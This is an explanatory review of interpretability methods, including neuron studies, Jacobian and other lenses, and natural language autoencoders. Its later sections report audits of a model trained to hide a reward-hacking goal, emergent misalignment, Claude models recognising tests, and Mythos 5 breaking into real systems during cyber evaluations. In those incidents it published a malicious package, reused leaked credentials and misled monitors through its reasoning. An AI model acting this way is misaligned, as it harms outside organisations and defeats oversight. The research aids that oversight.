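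Some participants saw images for neurons and others saw images for elements of a learned dictionary. To find an element to compare with a neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated the neuron most. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate the whole layer's activations on those images as sums of ten directions, with no negative numbers, and chose the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants did consistently better with the dictionary elements, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. It remained after the researchers controlled for a semantic confound they had found in earlier experiments of this kind.

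Colin and colleagues also measured how closely each dictionary element d lined up with a single neuron in a layer of p neurons:

alignment = (√p − sum of d's entries ÷ length of d) ÷ (√p − 1)

With four neurons, an element that uses only one of them scores (2 − 1) ÷ 1 = 1. An element that uses all four equally has a sum of 4 and a length of 2, so it scores (2 − 2) ÷ 1 = 0. ResNet50's elements were less aligned with neurons than VGG16's. ResNet50 was also the more interpretable network when people judged dictionary elements, but this advantage didn't show when they judged neurons.

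The growing gap in deeper layers fits Cammarata's view that older image networks have messy late layers. The comparison between networks fits it less well. ResNet50 is the newer design and has connections meant to help deep networks learn, yet its features are spread over more neurons. If such improvements make neurons cleaner, its features should have aligned more closely with individual neurons. Some other change in Cammarata's retrained networks may matter more, and testing the changes one at a time would show which.

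None of this directly supports sparse autoencoders. Colin and colleagues deliberately avoided them because the method's results depend more on training settings. The evidence also leaves the question open for language models, whose gated neurons and experts may encourage sparse activations.

### How many neurons, on which text

Some of the remaining disagreements are about facts that further experiments could settle. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extended the first Goodfire experiment to 23 open models. The test was how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. These are the results for families of ordinary models without experts:

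| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion weights | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Across Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Larger models therefore use a smaller share of their neurons for each prediction, but a larger number of them. This is consistent with the 200-neuron circuits, which only had to preserve a preference between two forms of a verb. Preserving a model's predictions on all kinds of text takes many more neurons.

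inneratom-ai also pointed out that Goodfire's figure leaves out the shared expert, a group of neurons that is active for every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together would bring the share needed down to 12%. The main finding survives, since most of the weak activations still contribute little, but the headline percentage is too favourable.

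Routing may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If the router sends mostly similar tokens to an expert, that expert's neurons will respond to a narrow range of tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective as routing did. The model Goodfire tested may differ, because its routing depends much less on the token itself.

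Researchers also disagree about how much weak activations matter. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that a neuron's effect on the output is spread fairly evenly over all inputs. It also found that inputs that activate a neuron weakly often differ from those that activate it most strongly, and proposed describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts. The paper tested its explanations on image networks, so both findings may be right. Running the same analysis on both kinds of network would show whether the findings differ because of the models or the methods.

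The choice of text could matter just as much. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked whether Goodfire's results would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, strange tokens that confuse models, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Neurons in BERT had already seemed to have different themes in different datasets. This matters especially for safety, because a description that works on ordinary text could fail on the unusual inputs that people most want to understand. testingthewaters suggests that, at a minimum, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

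### What counts as one concept

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. The John neuron has two jobs if we count the topics that activate it, but one if we count the words it promotes. Someone who watched the "do it yourself" neuron develop would say it has one job, while someone who saw only its top-activating texts might count two or three. Cammarata gives the similar example of closely related idioms in two languages, and argues that it matters little whether we count them as one thing or two.

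That is true for some purposes but not others. If a company used the John neuron to detect password cracking, discussions of the Gospels would set off false alarms. Switching the neuron off to stop the model from naming the program might also interfere with its answers about the Bible. A single description is enough, though, to explain why the model said "John".

The human experiments use a stricter standard than Cammarata does. Participants had to see a common pattern in the images without knowing how the unit had developed in training or how later layers used its output. A neuron could fail that test and still have a single function, so Colin and colleagues' results don't directly refute the 90% estimate.

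But the more generous standard can be too easy to meet. Almost any two things can be linked through enough intermediate steps, and a rater who knows that a neuron is supposed to have one job will tend to find one. Researchers could guard against this by mixing real neurons with fake ones, each made by combining texts that activate two different neurons, and asking raters who don't know which is which to count the jobs. If raters often found one job in the fakes too, the 90% figure would reflect their tendency to find a single job more than how Qwen's neurons work. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test Cammarata's estimate.

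## Translating internal states into words

To describe a neuron in words, someone has to find what the many texts that activate it, or its many later effects, have in common. Transformers also offer a quicker way to get words from a network. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so researchers can apply the unembedding, normally the last step, at an earlier layer and see which words score highest. Most older networks had no equivalent. AlexNet's fourth and fifth layers, for example, differ in size, so the same weights can't be applied to both.

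### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest version, the logit lens, dates from 2020:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the stream at some layer and position, norm is the model's final rescaling step and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result is what the model would predict if it skipped all the remaining layers. The method works fairly well in late layers, where few layers remain to change the stream. It often gives meaningless words in early layers because it assumes that a direction means the same thing at every depth.

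Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trained a correction for each layer ℓ:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the constants b_ℓ so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In models with up to 20 billion weights, the tuned lens was more predictive and reliable than the logit lens. But matching the final prediction is the wrong goal for finding out what the model has computed so far. If "spider" at a middle layer usually leads to the answer "8", the tuned lens can learn to output "8" there instead of "spider".

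### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens did tend to skip ahead in this way. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures cause and effect instead. They ran Claude models on 1,000 texts and used backpropagation to find how a small change to the stream at one layer and position would change the final stream there and at every later position. These rates of change form a matrix called the Jacobian. Averaging over texts and positions gives one matrix per layer:

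J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all texts and all positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the unembedding takes the logit for "the" from the first and the logit for "spider" from the second. At a middle layer the stream is (1, 0), so the logit lens ranks "the" higher. But suppose that, on average, a small increase in the first coordinate at this layer raises the two final coordinates by 0.2 and 0.9 times that increase. Then J_ℓh is (0.2, 0.9), and the J-lens ranks "spider" higher.

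On a single prompt about legs, the same change might also raise the score for "8". Averaging over unrelated texts removes most of that effect and leaves the general tendency to mention spiders. Counting later positions also matters, because an intermediate concept is rarely the next word. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, notes in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026) that versions limited to a single position were only mildly better than the logit lens.

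For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 is given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", none of the relevant numbers ranks high in readings from roughly the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues number layers by depth, from 0 to 100. "21" reaches the top of the list around layer 71, "42" reaches it about eight layers later, and "49", the answer, reaches it only in the final layers. Neither 21 nor 42 appears in the prompt or the output.

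### Swapping one concept for another

A number could appear in the readout and play no part in the calculation. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the strengths of two concepts and left the rest of the stream alone. If v_s and v_a are the directions for "spider" and "ant", and c_s and c_a are their strengths, then

new h = h + (c_s − c_a)(v_a − v_s)

If the spider direction has a strength of 3 and the ant direction has a strength of 0.5, swapping the two strengths subtracts 2.5 times the spider direction and adds 2.5 times the ant direction. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the swap changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unstated concept produced the answer that fit the new concept 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

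A less interesting possibility is that the spider direction overlaps with the direction for "8". If so, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should work at the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the animals took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth. However, when Nanda repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so the control may be less clear-cut in other models. Nanda found a rhyme harder to explain by such overlap. After "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to end the next line with "fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending and also the word before it, which went from "coming" to "morning".

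Gurnee and colleagues also measured concepts in a way that didn't use the lens, by comparing average activations. They split each resulting vector into a part that a few J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder, then swapped each part separately. These are the success rates, in per cent:

| What they swapped | New item among top five when the model names its choice | New answer first on two-step questions |
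|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88 | 60 |
| Readable part of the concept vector | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with the readable part held at its original value | 0 | 6 |

The first column of results isn't very surprising, because the method selects directions for their effect on words. The second column is much better evidence, because the model never outputs the concept that changed. The readable part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance in the vectors for the two-step questions.

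### What the model can do without it

Gurnee and colleagues call the readable part of the activations the J-space. They define it as the set of points that can be formed by adding together a small number of J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the residual stream.

A model can do some tasks without using the internal states that a readout translates into words. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal state. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Swapping the character count that Claude tracks to break lines had similar results. When the model was only continuing a text, no numbers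 appeared in the readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked for the line's length, number words appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

The researchers then removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to say next. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Performance on translation, summaries, sonnets and trivia questions fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

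The trivia result doesn't fit well with Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary that lists recalling simple facts among the things the J-space isn't needed for. As an example of flexible use, the summary describes a swap of "France" for "China" that changed the answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. In the full test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Small numbers may have representations that the lens doesn't capture, or the model may calculate with them elsewhere.

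### The global workspace interpretation

According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel without awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can read from. People can then report it, hold it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function in Claude. They also found that MLP layers amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, and that some attention heads specialise in copying J-lens directions between positions.

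The paper takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experience and doesn't claim that Claude reproduces the brain's architecture. A transformer has no obviously separate processors competing for entry, and information doesn't loop back within a single pass through the layers.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, responded in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They called the finding a landmark in consciousness research but listed several differences from humans. The J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts, whereas human working memory holds three or four items. It has no dedicated cells or self-sustaining activity. Claude also lacks a body and a lasting memory of events. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing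 entry of one interpretation into the workspace.

Gurnee and colleagues ran further experiments in response. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, the readout contained only about six of them at once across all the workspace layers, and only one or two in any single layer. The count of 25 therefore includes many related words for the same idea. To test for ignition, they blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country as the blend changed, then jumped to the other.

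This measurement didn't use the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at that depth. But a network can settle on one interpretation without a workspace, as Hinton and Shallice's small reading network did with its clean-up units.

The use of the Jacobian lens may explain some of the other properties. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that the lens favours directions along which small changes keep growing through the layers consistently across inputs. They say this preference explains earlier results with the lens, but take no position on whether it is related to a workspace.

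In the same commentary, Butlin and colleagues, who study AI consciousness, called the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that mechanistic interpretability had found in language models. But they remained very uncertain about subjective experience and doubted parts of the case for a workspace. In the review, Nanda accepted that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives useful access to it, but was not convinced of every detail and offered no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain. Separating these questions seems right, because the swaps directly support the working memory claim and would be just as useful if the comparison with the brain turned out to be wrong.

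### Missing concepts, false positives and better lenses

The J-lens can only name concepts that correspond to single tokens. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, so a reader has to notice that they belong together. Even a perfect list of words would not show how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model that is counting a spider's legs or one that is reading about eight spiders.

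The words available to describe an internal state depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's includes single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and Nanda's team found that one meaning "what does this mean" tended to appear on ambiguous sentences. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead derives a direction from the text of a whole phrase. To test whether its rankings of candidate phrases come from the activation, it swaps in a different activation and keeps the list of phrases fixed. If the ranking stays the same, the activation didn't produce it.

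Nanda expects many false positives, either because the lens is noisy or because people misread its output, and recommends using it to suggest hypotheses more than to confirm them. Gurnee and colleagues also report readouts they could not interpret. There are tens of thousands of possible words at every layer and position, so someone who searches long enough will find a suspicious one.

The J-lens also failed on GPT-2. In GPT-2 small, it ranked the model's actual next word lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the J-lens is supposed to show more than the next word, but it also did worse at predicting words up to five positions further on. Refitting it on five times as much text didn't help. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the logit lens works unusually well on it. The most likely explanation is that the J-lens needs larger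 models, since Nanda's replication on a 27-billion-weight model succeeded, though tests on two sizes of GPT-2 can't establish how large a model it needs. The method doesn't seem to need attention, since *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) applies it to Mamba, a family of recurrent language models that also have a residual stream.

A later version, the R-lens, improved the readings in early layers by replacing ordinary gradients with coefficients from relevance propagation, as RelP did for attribution patching. In a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4, while the J-lens showed it only at layer 20. The J-lens had therefore missed some readable content in the early layers, which weakens the claim that such content begins a third of the way through the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in a later instalment of *Circuits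 Updates*, noticed that some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each and learns to discard the bad ones. It found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier version.

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) treat the J-lens readout as an average over the words the model might produce later. They separate the words the model is about to produce from a few longer-lasting concepts, and report that their corrected lens finds the right intermediate concepts more often.

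### Descriptions in whole sentences

Other methods use a language model to describe an activation in sentences. Patchscopes inserts the activation into a second prompt and lets the model continue. If the prompt is "cat → cat; hello → hello; x →" and the activation replaces the one at "x", the model might write "spider". LatentQA, as Barez and colleagues describe it, fine-tunes a language model to describe activations. Its successors, Activation Oracles, take an activation and any question about it.

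Such training needs example answers, and nobody knows the right answer for most activations. Natural language autoencoders, which appeared in 2026, avoid this by checking whether a description is good enough to rebuild the activation. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, they use two copies of the model. The verbaliser receives the activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Both start by learning from summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each activation. They then train together to reduce

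error = ‖h − reconstruction from the description of h‖²

This resembles a sparse autoencoder with English text in place of the list of features. But a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a true description. If the verbaliser wrote "a recipe for soup" for every activation about fraud, and the reconstructor learned to map that phrase back to those activations, the reconstruction could be excellent. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early system whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes still did better at classifying the same activations.

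A verbaliser's description can also be inferred from the text alone. An activation contains a good deal of information about the words just before it, so a capable verbaliser could reconstruct the text and comment on that instead of on what the model had computed. One test is whether the verbaliser can produce a fact that the text doesn't state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested twelve models that had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Verbalisers trained on the original models named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. This is encouraging, but the hints were in the text, so the verbalisers might have worked out the word from them.

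Comparing two models helps with this problem. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the model with the secret and put the difference into words. Subtraction should remove much of what both models take from the text. The method recovered the secret word for most of the models, and further training on such differences improved the results on models not used in that training.

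*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. One test is to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English. The researchers first ask the model to answer from the essay, using 32 different wordings of the question, and then from the verbaliser's descriptions alone. If the model can answer from the essay, a correct description is no evidence that the verbaliser has revealed anything that asking the model wouldn't.

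### Asking the model itself

A model can also describe its own state, without a second network. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong, but naming a concept that is currently active might be easier than describing a procedure. In a test of this that Anthropic introduced in 2025, researchers add a concept's direction to the activations, tell the model that someone may have implanted a thought, and ask what it notices. The researchers know which concept they added, so they can check the model's answer, which they can't do for most questions about inner states.

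Gurnee and colleagues used a version of this test with 100 concepts, and the model named the added concept in most trials. For example, when they added the direction for "lightning" while the model read the question, it later reported a thought about lightning. The word didn't appear elsewhere in the answer, so the injection had not simply made the model say "lightning" repeatedly. Adding the readable part of a separately measured concept vector worked nearly as well, while the remainder rarely worked even at several times the strength. When the researchers switched off the 1% of attention heads that best copy J-lens directions between positions, the success rate fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not lower it.

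These controls show that the answer depends on the injected state, but not that the model can tell whether anything was injected. When the researchers injected nothing but began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". That word had already appeared in the readout while the model was reading the question. The model was apparently reporting a concept that was active but that nobody had implanted.

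Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether models can control which concepts are active. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the readout although the model wrote only the copied sentence. Instructions to ignore a concept made it appear less often than instructions to think about it, but more often than no instruction. But merely mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it, so much of this apparent control may be only a reaction to the word.

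## Audits of planted behaviours and investigations of deployed models

Someone who can see what a model is computing should learn things about its behaviour that other people miss. Researchers can test this by planting a flaw in a model and asking colleagues to find it without telling them what it is. When a deployed model does something harmful, investigators have no known answer to check their explanation against, and internal evidence has been much less conclusive.

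### Finding a hidden goal

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model the hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, the networks that score answers during training, even where their scoring is faulty. They first trained it on invented documents about such faults, for example that reward models overrate recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the faults and not to reveal its goal. The model also exploited faults that appeared only in the documents.

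Four teams who didn't know the goal then examined the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only chat with the model and failed to find the goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of audit as a test of whether researchers can understand what is going on inside a model, and lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders.

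The result is weaker evidence for internal tools than it looks, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained the documents about the faults. The fourth team had neither the data nor the weights. A better comparison would give every team the data and only some of them the weights.

In 2026, researchers planted smaller secrets in models, including hidden words, which verbalisers sometimes named, and a keyword in a poisoned model. GPT-6 Astra could tell which model was poisoned but never found the keyword. That would be enough for a company to decide against releasing the model, but not to predict when it would misbehave.

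Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because brief, narrow training could leave a clearer trace than gradual learning. Success on a test can also be misleading for other reasons. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception.

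### How bad code became bad character

Narrow training can also cause unintended flaws. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general harmful behaviour "emergent misalignment".

Later that year, researchers at OpenAI looked for its internal cause. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after training on wrong answers, and picked out the features whose activity had risen most. Strengthening one of these features made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned model behave better. In ordinary text, this feature responded most strongly to the words of morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it a "toxic persona"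 feature.

This may explain why the misconduct spreads. The model had already learned to represent such characters in its earlier training, and the wrong answers made that representation more active. A character who gives dangerous advice about cars is likely to give dangerous advice about money too. This would also explain why only a few hundred good examples restored the model's behaviour, since the training would only have to make the representation less active again.

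The evidence for this account is stronger than steering alone, which was weak evidence in the case of the truthfulness heads, because the researchers started from a change that training itself had made. The feature also became more active in models trained on data with a small share of wrong answers, before their answers had visibly worsened, so it could serve as an early warning. But a developer would have to know which feature to watch, and another kind of bad training might affect a different one.

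### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the disappearing misconduct

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

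The 8% figure is an unreliable estimate of the rate in ordinary use. It may be too low, because the subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, or too high, because subtracting a vector can disturb other parts of a model's computation. Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether a behaviour depends on the model's suspicion of a test or is a side effect of the intervention. Still, Anthropic had good reason not to trust the 0% figure, since a change along one direction was enough to bring misconduct back.

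The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team also didn't need a detailed account of how Sonnet recognises a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, seemed to show even more test awareness than Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable public model.

### Did Claude Mythos 5 know the internet was real?

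In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left internet access open. Anthropic said Claude had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. A post on LessWrong, *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, responded that people need a better way to think about a model's beliefs when its reasoning is motivated.

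In September, Anthropic withdrew the explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 had read that a user at its fictional target would regularly install a Python package that didn't yet exist on PyPI, the public site where most Python software comes from. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It eventually succeeded, and 15 outside systems installed the package. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

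In its written reasoning, the model generally called all this a simulation. But when Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said the systems were real at only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also interrupted the transcript at many points to ask whether the actions might affect real systems. Up to 88% of the model's answers acknowledged that they might just after it settled on its plan, but almost none did by the time it published the package.

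Anthropic then edited the transcript and ran the model again. When Anthropic added realistic evidence just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the evidence. Only a line explicitly stating that a host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs. The model therefore took some account of whether its targets were real, but a strong hint wasn't enough to stop it.

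The model's own earlier turns also seem to have made it more likely to continue. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed the reminder.

### What the internal tools added

These experiments used only text. Anthropic applied two internal tools to find out whether the model had doubts that it didn't write down. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word in ordinary text. Where the model described its environment as simulated, the lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Natural language autoencoders produce descriptions of activations in sentences. These descriptions presented the environment as real at 44 of the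 234 actions where the model explicitly called it simulated. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, but the description was of a real one that had loaded.

Anthropic regards this as weak evidence of unspoken doubts, inconclusive by itself. The descriptions may also be the verbaliser's own comments on the text. The verbaliser starts as a copy of Mythos 5, and fresh copies recognised most of the evidence as real, so it may have drawn that conclusion even if the model in the incident had not. Comparing its descriptions with what another copy infers from the same text would help distinguish these possibilities.

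The tools also produced signs of rationalisation. In 103 of 2,430 answers that called the actions harmless and the environment simulated, repeated descriptions of the activations mentioned rationalisation, for example as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic suggests that this too may be innocent, because an answer that argues the environment is simulated is already a justification for continuing, and the description may just summarise the text.

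The evidence is similarly thin for an unreleased research model in another of the incidents. When asked whether it would attack a target it knew to be real, this model answered no 225 times out of 300, but in 210 of those answers it carried on with its task anyway. Anthropic found a stable sign of rationalisation in ten of the 210, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. If that comparison group was just the remaining 15 answers, it is too small to tell us much, because 15 answers would contain no such sign about half the time even if the true rate were the same in both groups.

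Anthropic said that it trusted the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. For Claude Opus 4.7, edits to the text were enough to find out what mattered. This model had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's, and its reasoning openly described the site as real. These are the percentages of reruns in which it still accessed the company's system:

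| Change to the transcript | Only read data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 | 20.8 |
| Record showing an established business | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Notice that access is not permitted | 20.8 | 2.1 |
| Message from the operator forbidding access | 0 | 0 |

Further proof that the company was real had almost no effect on the model's behaviour, but signs that the attack was unauthorised did change it. The model had apparently assumed that a real company had agreed to take part. This explanation is better than any the internal tools produced for Mythos 5, because it correctly distinguishes the changes that stop the behaviour from those that don't. It doesn't explain how the assumption arose inside the model, and Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5 either.

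### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had its own incident with Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute did not yet know when the model understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

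Newer Claude models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the models detecting that they are in a test. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when their output had correctly identified the environment as simulated.

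Recognising a test can therefore make a model behave better or worse. Sonnet 4.5 apparently behaved better when it suspected an alignment test, whereas the later models did things in a simulation that they might not have done to real people. A reliable internal measure of suspicion would help investigators interpret both results, but probes for test awareness still depend too heavily on the format of the prompt to provide one.

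### Why two leading teams changed their aims

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse engineer models completely and would concentrate on problems whose solution could soon make AI safer. Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that progress on the more ambitious aim had disappointed them. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that had become important, which involve large models, long written reasoning and many actions in complex environments. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, backup components made ablations hard to interpret, and there was no sign that models designed to be interpretable would become cheap enough to compete with leading ones. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports the view that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

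The team now looks for a task on current models that measures progress towards a larger goal, and tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading a model's reasoning, probing and steering. It adopted this approach partly because of its experience with autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to reduce reconstruction error without knowing how small the error had to be or what reducing it would let them do. They learned more from comparing autoencoder features with ordinary probes, because the results mostly contradicted their prediction.

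In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons included the growing need to investigate incidents, catch misbehaviour during training and use, and anticipate how training will shape a model.

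Another reason was that written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident when it was not shown the model's reasoning. With the reasoning, it would have flagged only about 1%, because the mentions of a simulation led it to classify the actions as permitted.

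### The case for full reverse engineering

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that people can't meaningfully predict a model's harmful behaviour without knowing its internal mechanisms, and so they struggle to rule it out. This is the main safety argument for understanding models more deeply. Finding and suppressing one bad feature does not show that the rest of the model is safe.

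In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned theirs around a benefit within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. A third said that curiosity had also driven the AI research that created the present dangers. A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability did not regret the change, and wrote that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

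*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to how the new approach measures success. Studying internals takes more resources than studying inputs and outputs. If it has to beat methods that need fewer resources on some metric, the research that survives will be whatever beat them, whether or not it explained anything. The post regards natural language autoencoders as a failure because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and because the verbaliser can invent the thoughts people want to monitor.

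That warning is fair for some metrics, but a metric can also test understanding. Nanda, Engels and colleagues would accept any falsifiable prediction that follows from an explanation, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. A more serious weakness of their approach is that someone has to think of the task. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. A complete account of the model might have revealed the danger without such a test, but nobody has one for any large model, and waiting for one would have left Anthropic with a misleading score of 0% for Sonnet 4.5.

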